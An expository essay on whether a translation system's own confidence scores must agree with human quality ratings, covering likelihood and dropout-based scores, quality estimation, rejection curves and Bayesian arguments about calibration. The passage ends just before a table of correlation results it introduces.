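# Must a Model's Confidence in Its Own Output Agree with Human Ratings of Quality?

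## Two ways to score a machine's output

Confidence estimation and quality estimation both score machine-generated text without a correct answer to compare it with. Both have a long history in machine translation. A person who reads no German cannot tell a good English translation of a German sentence from a fluent mistake, so a score that indicates a likely mistake is useful. The software can then withhold the translation or send the German sentence to a human translator. Either step is called rejection.

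A translation's score can come from the system that produced it or from a separate model. The system's probabilities, the agreement among several of its attempts, and its own verdict when a user asks for one all count as self-assessed confidence. A trained estimator is a separate model fitted to the scores people gave to earlier translations. Its task is quality estimation (QE), which means predicting how good an output is without a reference answer.

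In 2020 two groups took opposite positions on how a model's confidence in its output relates to human ratings. Xiao, Gomez and Gal, in *Wat zei je?*, wrote that a system's confidence in a translation "does not have to be correlated to human judgement". Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, assumed that the more confident the system, the better the translation, and used confidence to predict human ratings. Whether both can be right depends partly on how the confidence scores and human ratings are produced, and partly on what it means to say that they "must" agree.

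### Scores from inside the system

Xiao and colleagues' test data includes the German sentence *Im Grunde genommen sind vegane Gerichte für alle da.* The human reference translation is "Essentially, vegan dishes are for everyone." Their system produced "Basically vegan dishes are there for everyone."

The system builds the English sentence one word at a time. (Real systems work with fragments of words, but whole words will do here.) At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the German sentence and the English words already in place. After "Basically vegan dishes are", a good share of the probability might go to "for", "there" and "available", and hardly any to "purple". A search procedure then settles on a full sentence, usually beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences going at each step. The probability of the whole sentence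 is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the German sentence, *y* is the English sentence, *T* is the number of English words, and $y_{<t}$ is the string of English words before the *t*-th.

A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every word, so on this measure long sentences would nearly always look more doubtful than short ones. The likelihood score gets round this by taking logarithms and averaging them:

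$$\text{likelihood score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose the seven words of the vegan sentence had the probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.8 (the figures are invented). Their product is about 0.1. Their logarithms add up to −2.32 and average −0.33, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.72 per word. A score of 0 would mean certainty at every step, and lower scores mean less confidence. Most of the doubt in this example comes from "Basically" and "there", where the German can be translated in more than one way. Xiao and colleagues' baseline, the beam score, is similar but divides the same sum by a function that grows more slowly with length than *T* does.

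The likelihood score uses only one sentence. Another approach has the system translate the same German sentence several times, with some randomness, and measures how much the results differ. Monte Carlo dropout supplies the randomness by switching off random units of the network on each run. Xiao and colleagues print five translations of the vegan sentence sampled this way. Two are identical except for a comma. Another drops "there". A fourth opens with "Essentially" and describes the dishes as "available". The last ends in "for all" and leaves the adjective half in German, as "vegane".

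The score is the average similarity across every pair of samples, so five samples give ten comparisons. Fomicheva and colleagues measured similarity with Meteor, an automatic measure that gives some credit for synonyms. A much cruder measure, which illustrates the idea just as well, is the fraction of all the distinct words in two samples that appear in both. Its average over the ten pairs is 0.63 for the vegan sentence. For another sentence in the same test data, about a pilot project in Nevada, all five samples are identical and the average is 1. Xiao and colleagues' score, BLEUVar, measures disagreement instead. It is 0 for the Nevada sentence and 3,122 for the vegan one, on a scale that ends at about 9,000.

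The five vegan samples mean nearly the same thing. The system is uncertain about wording, and the calculation doesn't distinguish choosing among good phrasings from guessing among bad ones.

### What people rate, and what an estimator predicts

The simplest way to get a human rating is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. Fomicheva and colleagues told their raters what each range meant. A score of up to 10 meant an incorrect translation, 11 to 29 meant a few correct keywords but a different overall meaning, and 30 to 50 meant major mistakes. A translation scoring 51 to 69 was understandable but had typos or grammatical errors, one scoring 70 to 90 kept closely to the meaning of the source, and one scoring above 90 was perfect. "Basically vegan dishes are there for everyone" would probably score above 70.

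Three professional translators rated each sentence. If their scores spanned more than 30 points, another rater replaced the most divergent score, and this was repeated until the scores converged. For the test and development data, a second agency supplied three more ratings. Some raters are harsher than others, so Fomicheva and colleagues restated each score relative to that rater's own average and spread before averaging across raters. Even so, two raters of the same sentence differed by 11 to 14 points on average, depending on the language pair. A "human rating" in this literature is therefore usually an average over people who disagree somewhat, and no score can be expected to match it perfectly.

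The main alternative is to count errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each faulty stretch of text and its severity, and each error subtracts a set number of points. WMT (2025), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, published the weights for its evaluation contest: a minor punctuation error subtracts 0.1 points, any other minor error 1 point, and a major error 5. The score starts at 0 and has no lower limit, so six major errors give −30. A rater who objected only to the missing comma after "Basically" would give the vegan sentence −0.1, and one who also found "there" clumsy would give it −1.1. Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. The rater first marks the errors, without sorting them into categories, and then scores the text on a slider from 0 to 100.

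A trained estimator learns to predict such numbers from many examples that people have already scored. Its input is the source sentence and the translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and the score to predict is 25%. The usual estimator needs neither the translating system's probabilities nor a reference translation, so it can score the output of any system or person.

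Other scores compare the output with a reference. BLEU, the best known, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences it shares with the reference. The vegan sentence gets only 34.5, largely because "Basically" does not match "Essentially" and the reference has no "there". Much of the evidence on confidence uses BLEU in place of human ratings, and the two can differ a lot on a single sentence.

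### Measuring agreement

The vegan sentence's likelihood score of −0.33 and a rating of, say, 80 are on different scales, so "agreement" between them can't mean equality. Most studies instead compute the correlation between scores and ratings over many outputs. Pearson's *r* is 1 if the ratings rise in a straight line with the score, 0 if there is no straight-line relation, and −1 if they fall in a straight line. Rank correlations measure only how well the two orderings match.

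Correlation is a poor measure of what a user gains by rejecting outputs. To measure that gain, researchers draw a retention curve. They remove the least confident outputs step by step and plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share kept. If the confidence score is useful, average quality rises as the least confident outputs are removed. Quality can be a human rating or another measure. Xiao and colleagues used BLEU, so their curves show whether confidence tracks closeness to a reference translation and are only indirect evidence about human opinion.

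The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) boils the curve down to one number. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, set out the calculation for programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, and it is the same for translation. One takes the area *A* under the curve for the score in question, for a perfect rejecter (the "oracle") that always removes the worst output next, and for rejection at random:

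$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means the score does as well as the oracle, a PRR of 0 means it does no better than rejecting outputs at random, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

In an invented example, people rate four translations, giving the Nevada sentence 90, the vegan sentence 80, a badly flawed translation 40 and a broken one 10. The system's confidence puts them in the same order, except that it ranks the flawed translation above the vegan one. The table gives the average rating of the translations that remain, and the plain average of each column stands in for the area under the curve.

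| Translations kept | Oracle | Confidence score | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | 85 | 65 | 55 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 55 |

The PRR is (70 − 55) / (75 − 55), or 0.75, but it depends on how much of the curve is included. *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, from the LM-Polygraph toolkit for measuring the uncertainty of language models, lets the user stop at a set share of rejected outputs, such as half, since few people would run a service that withholds nearly everything. Stopping at half in the example leaves out the last row and lowers the PRR to 0.56. Two PRR figures are comparable only if they cover the same range of the curve.

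PRR depends only on how a score ranks the outputs, so a score can have a PRR of 1 and still be useless for judging how good any one output is. Calibration is a stricter property. It requires stated confidence to match the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% likely to be acceptable are acceptable.

### From confidence estimation to quality estimation

Researchers in machine translation took the idea of confidence estimation from speech recognition. In the early standard work, *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004), Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues set out to determine whether a translation was correct. Because "correctness" has no obvious meaning in translation, they tried several definitions. For whole sentences, they used automatic scores against reference translations rather than human ratings, labelled the top 5% or 30% "correct", and trained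 classifiers on 91 features to identify those translations.

In *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, Quirk (2004) had people grade a few hundred Spanish–English translations of technical text from 1 to 4 and fitted a model to the grades. Models trained on this small set did better than models trained on a larger set with automatic labels. Quirk called the model a "confidence measure", though by today's usage it is a trained estimator. So almost from the start, the word "confidence" covered both of the things that the 2020 dispute distinguishes.

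The task's name changed around 2009. In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) still called it confidence estimation, but widened it from sorting good from bad to predicting a continuous quality score. Much the same group presented *Sentence-level confidence estimation for MT* at the same conference in Barcelona. By 2012 the new name had replaced the old one, and WMT's *Shared Task* (2012) on the subject was titled "Quality Estimation".

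Specia and colleagues divided their 84 features into two groups. The 54 glass-box features came from inside the translation system, such as its model score and the number of alternatives it had considered. The black-box features, such as sentence lengths, mismatched punctuation and how common the word sequences were, needed only the two texts and some general language data. Taken singly, the best glass-box feature correlated at about 0.5 with the ratings of professional translators, and the best black-box feature at up to 0.4. But adding the glass-box features to the black-box ones reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.690 on a scale from 1 to 4.

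That evidence comes from one dataset and one older, statistical system, so it can't show that internal signals are worthless in general. But it gave people a good practical reason to stop using them. Black-box features were quicker to compute, worked for commercial systems whose internals outsiders couldn't see, and allowed comparison between systems. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, a 2024 survey, divides the later history into methods that use hand-designed features, deep learning and large language models. With deep learning, the estimators began to learn their own features from the two texts, and Fomicheva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the best neural estimators used no internal information from the translation system. They proposed looking at that information again to see what had been missed.

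### The WMT25 evaluation task

The largest recent comparison of automatic scores with human ratings is the WMT25 shared task on translation evaluation. It covered 16 language pairs, most of them from English, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. Lavie and colleagues describe 48 automatic scorers: established baselines, entries from research teams, and 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted for a score. Some scorers used reference translations, which were available for 14 of the pairs.

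Human annotators rated 14 language pairs by the ESA method, with two separate annotations for each translation, and the other two pairs (English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese) by MQM. The main results use the first ESA annotation as the standard because the second arrived too late for a full analysis. Having two annotations makes it possible to treat one annotator as an automatic scorer and measure how well one person's ratings predict another's.

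Two tests measure how well automatic scores agree with human ones. The segment-level test takes two translations of the same source segment, here usually about a paragraph, and checks whether the scorer ranks them in the same order as the annotator did, allowing for ties. The system-level test takes two translation systems and compares how clearly the automatic scores favour one of them with how clearly the human scores do.

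The organisers deliberately made the task hard by choosing source texts that a program had predicted to be difficult and having annotators work on the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. WMT25's segment measure also tests a different ability from the one needed for rejection. It tests how well a scorer compares many systems' translations of one text, while a translation service deciding what to withhold has to find the bad translations among one system's translations of many texts. A scorer could be good at the first task and poor at the second.

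One entry, from UvA-MT, bears directly on self-assessed confidence. The team adjusted a language model, Gemma 3 12B, so that its likelihoods would better match estimated quality, then submitted the average likelihood of each translation as its score. The same model was also entered in WMT's translation contest, so some of the translations it scored were its own. Only for those do the scores reflect a model's confidence in its own output.

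### What "must" could mean

Suppose raters give the vegan sentence 85 and the system's confidence in it is low. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on the sense in which we expected the two scores to agree, and there are at least four.

Agreement with human ratings might be part of what confidence means. If so, a number that doesn't follow quality isn't confidence in the translation, and the low score for the vegan sentence measured something else, perhaps how many ways it can be said in English. No experiment will settle whether this is right, because it is a claim about a concept.

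Rationality might instead require confidence to agree with human ratings. Whatever "confidence" means, an agent with good evidence of how people judge its work ought to adjust its confidence to fit that evidence. This requirement applies only when the agent has such evidence, and a translation model trained only on pairs of sentences has no human ratings in its training data.

Or "must" might mean "must, if the score is to be useful for rejecting bad translations". A service that withholds low-confidence output will withhold a good sentence about vegan dishes that scores low, and if this happens often enough, rejecting output at random would work just as well. On this reading, the requirement comes from the score's purpose, which doesn't settle whose idea of a bad translation counts.

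Finally, it might be a forecast that confidence and ratings will correlate in the systems people actually build. If so, one sentence about vegan dishes matters very little compared with the correlation over thousands of sentences.

Xiao and colleagues reject the claims about meaning and about what rationality requires. They appeal to Bayesian epistemology, on which a degree of belief is subjective and needn't match the frequency of mistakes. Fomicheva and colleagues make a prediction and test it. The two papers are consistent on these points. Both also address usefulness, and both groups want a score that separates translations a reader can rely on from those a reader can't.

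There are three views on that question. The first is that confidence need not agree with human ratings, because confidence describes the state of the model and the ratings describe the text. The second is that the two should agree, and that any disagreement comes from a flaw in how the confidence was computed or how the system was trained. The third is that decisions to reject an output should be based on a separate estimator fitted to human ratings, whatever the system's own confidence.

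## The case that confidence need not agree with human ratings

Xiao and colleagues wrote that a translation system's own assessment of its output need not follow human opinion, or even "correlate with empirical mistakes". They said this in an appendix, while explaining how their work differed from WMT's 2019 quality-estimation contest. One task in that contest required a score that correlates with human judgement, whereas Xiao and colleagues wanted the system's own assessment.

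On their view, confidence describes how much the system has learned that is relevant to the sentence it is translating. Suppose someone who knows German but no Dutch translates a Dutch sentence by guessing from the words that look German, and gets it right by luck. A rater who sees only the result might give it 95. The translator was still right to have little confidence in it, and the high rating would not be a reason to be more confident next time.

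Self-assessed confidence also has a practical advantage over a trained estimator, which needs translations that people have already scored or corrected. Often there are none. A team building a system for a new language pair may have no ratings, and a team doing active learning, which means choosing the sentences that would teach the system most and paying people to translate them, has none either. Even where ratings exist, they cover only the kinds of text that raters saw. Self-assessed confidence needs only the sentence pairs that trained the translation system, and one can compute it for any input, including kinds of text that no rater has seen.

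### Uncertainty about the weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts until the network reproduces the training translations well. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, but many others would have fitted the data about equally well. These settings mostly give similar outputs for sentences like those in the training data, because they all fit that data, but their outputs for other sentences may differ greatly. The likelihood score comes from one setting, so it can be high even when equally good settings would have produced a different translation. Uncertainty about which setting is right is called epistemic uncertainty. It reflects what the model hasn't learned, and more data could reduce it.

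A Bayesian keeps every setting and gives each a weight according to how well it fits. Write $\omega$ for a setting of the network's weights and *D* for the training data. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(\omega)$, the prior, is how plausible the setting was before training, and $p(D \mid \omega)$ is how probable the setting makes the training translations. The result, $p(\omega \mid D)$, is the posterior. To get the probability of an English sentence *y* for a source sentence *x*, one averages over all the settings:

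$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, because $p(D)$ is a sum over every possible setting. Variational inference avoids the sum by choosing a simpler family of distributions and looking for the member closest to the posterior.

Monte Carlo dropout does that with little computation. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) recounts that engineers first used dropout to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. Each training step switches off a random selection of units, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. Gal, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had argued earlier that training with dropout amounts to variational inference if the dropout rate is right. If so,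 running the network repeatedly with dropout on draws samples from an approximate posterior. Each run uses a slightly different network, and training pushed all of these networks to translate the German training sentences well without pushing them to agree about Dutch.

### From samples to a score

With numbers, disagreement among samples is easy to measure by their variance. The usual formula needs the mean, and there is no such thing as the mean of ten sentences. But the variance also equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws, which requires only a way of measuring how far apart two samples are. Xiao and colleagues used 1 − BLEU as that distance, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. For *N* translations $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of the source sentence *x*, each from a different dropout run with beam search,

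$$\text{BLEUVar}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \left(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\right)^2$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once with each sentence as the reference, because BLEU can differ between the two. Ten samples give 90 terms, so the maximum is 90, or 9,000 in the paper's plots, which multiply the sum by 100. A BLEUVar of 1,500 from ten samples means an average squared distance of about 0.17, so two samples typically have a BLEU of about 59 on the usual 100-point scale. At 6,000, the typical BLEU is about 18, which means the samples have little in common.

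The system outputs the sampled translation that disagrees least with the others, the nearest thing to a mean. The beam score applies to a different translation, which the ordinary network produces without dropout. Differences between the two methods' curves therefore reflect the translations as well as the confidence scores.

BLEUVar also can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning, as the vegan sentence showed. It is presented as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it also partly measures the ordinary freedom to say the same thing in several ways, which more training data wouldn't remove. Semantic entropy, a later measure, groups samples by meaning to avoid this problem.

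### The German and Dutch experiment

The main experiment used a Transformer, the standard design for translation networks, trained on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs. The network then received 3,000 German sentences and 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, and someone who reads neither language might not notice the switch. The network could not reject an input, so it produced English of a sort for every sentence.

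One Dutch sentence, about indebted countries in the euro zone, mentions *de dreiging van staatsbankroeten*, the threat of state bankruptcies. One sample translates this as "the three of state bankrbankrbankr" and another as "the three-three of the bankrbankrbankrall", probably because *dreiging* begins with *drei*, German for "three". BLEUVar for the sentence is 8,617, close to the maximum, and the translation's BLEU against the human reference is 1.9.

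The averages show the same gap at every length of output:

| Length of output | Average BLEUVar, German input | Average BLEUVar, Dutch input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,580 | 4,772 |
| 11–20 | 1,867 | 5,388 |
| 21–30 | 1,614 | 5,580 |
| 31–40 | 1,508 | 6,039 |
| 41–50 | 1,503 | 6,706 |
| 51 or more | 2,794 | 7,043 |

Average uncertainty is lowest for German sentences of medium length. The paper attributes this to the training data, 54% of which fell in the 21–50 length range. In Dutch, uncertainty rises with sentence length, and even the shortest group has a far higher average than the most uncertain German group.

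When all 6,000 sentences were pooled and ranked by BLEUVar, the more confident half produced nearly the same retention curve as the German sentences alone, so most of the German must have landed in that half. The beam score did much worse, as did a score that averaged the likelihood of one translation over several dropout runs. The improvement evidently came from comparing whole translations with one another, not from dropout alone.

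BLEUVar was also useful within the German set. The most confident 20% of translations had a BLEU of 42.9, against 32.1 for a random 20%. Sentence length probably doesn't explain the gain. Long sentences might be harder to translate and leave more room for disagreement, but keeping the shortest 20% gave a BLEU of only 29.6, worse than choosing at random.

A milder test changed the subject of the text rather than its language. A model trained on 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary was tested on news and on European Parliament proceedings. BLEUVar clearly beat the other two scores on both, and the beam score behaved erratically on the parliamentary text.

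But the advantage disappeared on familiar input with ample training data. For English-to-German news, with a model trained on the full 4.6 million pairs, the plain beam score did slightly better than BLEUVar, even when BLEUVar used five times as many dropout samples. This fits the paper's theory reasonably well. If the training data determine how to translate ordinary news, the different networks produce similar translations and there is little epistemic uncertainty left to measure. A service with a well-trained system and ordinary input would therefore have gained nothing from the extra computation.

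### What the experiments show about human ratings

None of these experiments used human ratings, so they can't show directly that confidence need not agree with them. In the most striking experiment, the two would almost certainly have agreed, because the translations from Dutch were mostly nonsense, BLEUVar was high, indicating low confidence, and any rater would have scored them near the bottom. The translator who guesses right from a language they don't know is a good thought experiment, but such a case would count against BLEUVar in a retention curve, and BLEUVar does well on those curves because such cases are rare.

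The evaluation of BLEUVar depends on some agreement between confidence and quality. A confidence score unrelated to quality would produce a flat retention curve, which would have counted as a failure. The paper's introduction even offers the result as evidence that the model's epistemic uncertainty "correlates with mistranslations". This doesn't strictly contradict the appendix, because confidence can correlate with quality without being required to. But the paper does use the correlation, so the appendix disclaims at most a requirement to agree with human raters in particular.

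Even the agreement with BLEU is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. When a source sentence has several good English translations, its BLEUVar is high because the samples differ in wording, and its BLEU is probably low because the output differs in wording from the single reference. The vegan sentence has a high BLEUVar and a low BLEU, though its translation is perfectly acceptable. Some of the gain from 32.1 to 42.9 must come from removing sentences like this, so human ratings would improve less. I expect they would still improve, but these figures don't show by how much.

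The paper supports this claim with an experiment that used models trained on 50,000, 100,000 and 4.6 million English–German sentence pairs and ran them on the same news test. Nearly every sentence had a high BLEUVar when the model had little training data, and BLEUVar fell as the data increased. The paper interprets this to mean that high BLEUVar can show that a model needs more training data, and that this is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings.

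The experiment shows that the level of a model's uncertainty depends on how much it has learned, but that level does not affect the correlation with human ratings. If a smaller training set added 3,000 to the BLEUVar of every sentence and changed nothing else, the correlation between BLEUVar and the ratings would stay the same. The level would matter to a service with a fixed cut-off, however. If the service withheld everything above 4,000, it would let the vegan sentence through with the larger training set and stop it with the smaller one.

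Across the three models, BLEU rose as BLEUVar fell, so the more confident models were also better. Within the models trained on little data, BLEUVar also ranked sentences by quality much better than the beam score did. Overall, the appendix is stronger evidence for a link between confidence and quality than against one.

The claim that trained estimators can't handle unfamiliar input also has no experiment behind it, because the paper didn't run an estimator on the Dutch sentences. An estimator fitted to ratings of German–English translations might have failed on them, or it might have detected that "bankrbankrbankr" isn't English.

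I think a narrower claim is still worth making. A team can build a useful confidence score without human ratings, and a low score for a translation that people like isn't necessarily a fault, since the system may have had little evidence to base the translation on. In active learning, the aim is to find sentences the system would learn from, not to agree with ratings. A garbled source sentence may get a terrible translation and still not be worth translating by hand. But a score used to reject translations would be useless if it had no relation to quality over many translations, whatever it indicated about the model.

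### What Bayesian epistemology permits

The remaining support for the stronger claim is an appeal to Bayesian epistemology, for which Xiao and colleagues cite the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bayesian epistemology represents degrees of belief, or credences, as numbers from 0 to 1. It covers which sets of credences are rational and how evidence should change them.

The orthodox position, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, does support them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, this position has only two requirements. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and someone who learns a new fact must update by conditioning, which means adopting the credences they previously held on the supposition that the fact was true. Neither requirement involves frequencies, mistakes or other people's opinions.

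These two demands permit too much. The entry's own example, a person who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, can satisfy both. So could a translation program that was 99% confident in every sentence it produced, Dutch included, if it started with strange enough assumptions. If this is the sense in which confidence doesn't have to match mistakes, the claim is true, but it gives no reason to prefer BLEUVar to a program that is always confident.

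Many Bayesians ask for more. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective view, thought that if someone habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for them to have is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony later proposed judging credences by their calibration. Other philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* groups under "forward-looking Bayesianism", start from where credences ought to end up. One version requires initial credences that would, where possible, lead to high confidence in the truth as evidence accumulates, and *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends such convergence as a fundamental norm. On these views, a model would be defective if its confidence remained unrelated to its mistakes no matter how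 much evidence it received.

The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention an objection from the philosopher James M. Joyce to using calibration as a standard. A made-up case illustrates it. It rains on half the days of the year. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 80% on every day that turns out wet and 20% on every day that turns out dry. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 80%, but is closer to the truth every day. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, and a translation service deciding what to withhold would prefer the same kind of confidence score. Confidence can disagree with frequencies and still be the more useful guide if it ranks the cases well.

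### Dawid's theorem

Bayesian theory itself poses a further difficulty for the appeal to subjective belief. The statistician Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster must expect to be well calibrated if their credences obey the laws of probability and they learn the result of each forecast before making the next.

Dawid wrote about rain, but the result carries over. Imagine a translation system that states, for each translation, the probability that raters will find it acceptable. The raters give their verdict before the system goes on to the next sentence. Now choose some of the translations for a test, by any rule that uses only what the system knew before each verdict. The rule might pick all the translations to which the system gave a probability near 30%. Let $p_k$ be the proportion of the chosen translations that raters accepted, up to the *k*-th sentence,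 and $\pi_k$ the average probability that the system gave them. If the rule goes on choosing translations for ever, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

with probability 1 according to the system's own credences.

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the stated probability is the system's expected value for the verdict, given all the information it has. Its expected value for the next error, the verdict minus the forecast, is therefore zero at every step, whatever happened before. So, according to the system's own probabilities, the errors don't tend to build up in one direction, and their average approaches zero over a long run, just as the surplus of heads over tails divided by the number of tosses does for a fair coin.

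The condition about feedback matters most to the claim that confidence needn't match human judgement. A coherent system that kept learning what raters thought would have to expect its confidence in their approval to be related to their approval. But the translation system in the 2020 experiments never learns what raters think. The closest it gets to feedback in training is receiving the next word of the reference translation after each attempt to predict it, so if we should expect calibration anywhere, it is for individual words. Yet Kumar and Sarawagi, whom the 2020 paper cites, found that most of the translation models they examined were badly calibrated word by word.

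Without feedback, the theory supports Xiao and colleagues' position much better. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered a forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes and who treats a set of events as interchangeable. Such a forecaster expects to be well calibrated on those events only if the forecaster also regards them as independent. A translation system's mistakes are seldom independent, because they come from the same weights. Suppose a system has a 50% credence that it learned legal German properly. If it did, it will translate nearly every contract clause correctly, and if it didn't, hardly any. Its confidence in each clause should then be 50%, but the share it gets right will be close to either 100% or 0, so the system rationally expects to be miscalibrated. A few verdicts on its first clauses would change that by showing whether it had learned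 legal German properly.

I think this is the best Bayesian argument that confidence needn't match mistakes, though Xiao and colleagues don't make it. It covers confidence that is too high or too low across a whole class of sentences, but not confidence that ranks sentences badly when the system has the information to rank them well. BLEUVar also isn't a probability. To check whether it is calibrated, someone would first have to use translations of known quality to work out what chance of an acceptable translation goes with a score of 3,122.

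### Whether the theorem asks too much

Dawid regarded the theorem as bad news for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one knows it might happen, yet a coherent forecaster with feedback must give miscalibration a probability of zero. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and over many days 80% of the actual temperatures turn out higher. If she is coherent, she has to attribute this to luck. Correcting her forecasts in response would be incoherent, because they were already supposed to take the whole record into account. Dawid wondered whether some coherent set of credences might avoid the problem by never being miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

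The statistician Joseph Kadane was less troubled, arguing in a comment printed with Dawid's paper that coherence is a mild requirement and doesn't imply that anyone's beliefs fit the world. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a coherent forecaster's confidence will match what happens.

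Belot sharpened that point in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). Suppose it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Whatever the forecaster does, snow is more frequent than the low forecasts imply and less frequent than the high ones imply, so no method of forecasting is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Belot proved that, for any given method, the sequences on which it fails are "typical" in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding a stretch of days to the sequence, a player who wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration can always do so, whatever the other does. Bayesian forecasters are thus certain that they will be calibrated, although in this sense they typically fail. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argued more broadly that results of this kind make arrogance rationally mandatory.

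The topological sense of "typical" may not be the right one. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that, by this standard, the sequences of coin tosses in which half the tosses are heads in the long run form a small, untypical set, although a fair coin produces one with probability 1. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, some of Belot's critics argue that the standard is self-defeating because it too requires extreme credences about long-run frequencies. The question matters less for translation, because source sentences don't normally come from an adversary who has already read the confidence scores. Belot's result is a good reason to check a system's confidence against outcomes rather than treat Dawid's theorem as a guarantee, but it doesn't support the idea that a mismatch is acceptable.

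All this assumes that a dropout score is a degree of belief, which is doubtful. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) concluded that the distribution dropout produces is a poor fit to the true posterior and "essentially non-Bayesian". *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a finding that Monte Carlo dropout tends to give much the same uncertainty everywhere, even for inputs that lie between or beyond the training examples, where uncertainty should rise. The Dutch experiment shows that a dropout score can rise sharply on unfamiliar text, but Dutch fed to a German system is an extreme case. The paper reporting that experiment also warned that its method might underestimate uncertainty and let some unfamiliar inputs through. Calling the method "Bayesian" therefore doesn't establish that a low BLEUVar means the system has learned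 what it needed.

In his 1982 paper, Dawid made a more practical suggestion for programs that output probabilities, using the example of a medical diagnosis system that its developers tune on one group of patients and apply to others. Nobody assumes the system is infallible. Doctors use it while it seems to work, and when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients, someone modifies or discards it. This avoids the paradoxes of self-confidence, because the people checking the program don't have to accept its credences. A translation system is a program of this sort. If its low-confidence translations turned out to be as good as the rest, its operators would have good reason to change the score, and they could do so without first settling whether it had been a rational degree of belief.

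## The case that confidence should predict human ratings

The simplest way to check a confidence score is to ask people to rate the translations and see whether the ratings rise with the score. Fomicheva and colleagues did this in 2020 for six translation systems. They assumed that translations are better when the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output, is more confident. Anyone who accepts that assumption will treat a weak correlation with the ratings as a fault in the confidence score, whereas Xiao and colleagues could have accepted a weak correlation.

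There is good reason to expect confidence to predict human ratings, because training raises the probability that a translation system gives to human translations. If the system has learned well, a probable sentence is one that a human translator might have written, and raters usually like those. The argument is weaker when the system has learned badly, or when a source sentence has so many good translations that none of them is very probable.

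### Six language pairs

The six systems were trained on very different amounts of data, from fewer than 700,000 sentence pairs each for Sinhala–English and Nepali–English to more than 22 million each for English–German and English–Chinese. Professional translators rated 10,000 translations of Wikipedia sentences for each language pair, and the correlations below come from 1,000 of those translations.

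The confidence scores came from the system's probabilities, from dropout and from attention. The simplest was the likelihood score. D-TP applies the same formula many times. The system translates the sentence in the normal way, then scores that one translation 30 times with dropout on, so that each run uses slightly different weights $\omega_n$:

$$\text{D-TP} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \omega_n)$$

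A translation gets a high D-TP only if most of these thinned-out networks assign it a high probability. Another score measured the similarity between translations sampled under dropout. The attention scores measured how widely the network spread its attention over the source words while producing each output word, in the hope that unfocused attention would indicate a bad translation.

For comparison, Fomicheva and colleagues trained two estimators on 7,000 rated translations per language pair. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings. The last column shows results for the stronger estimator, which builds on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

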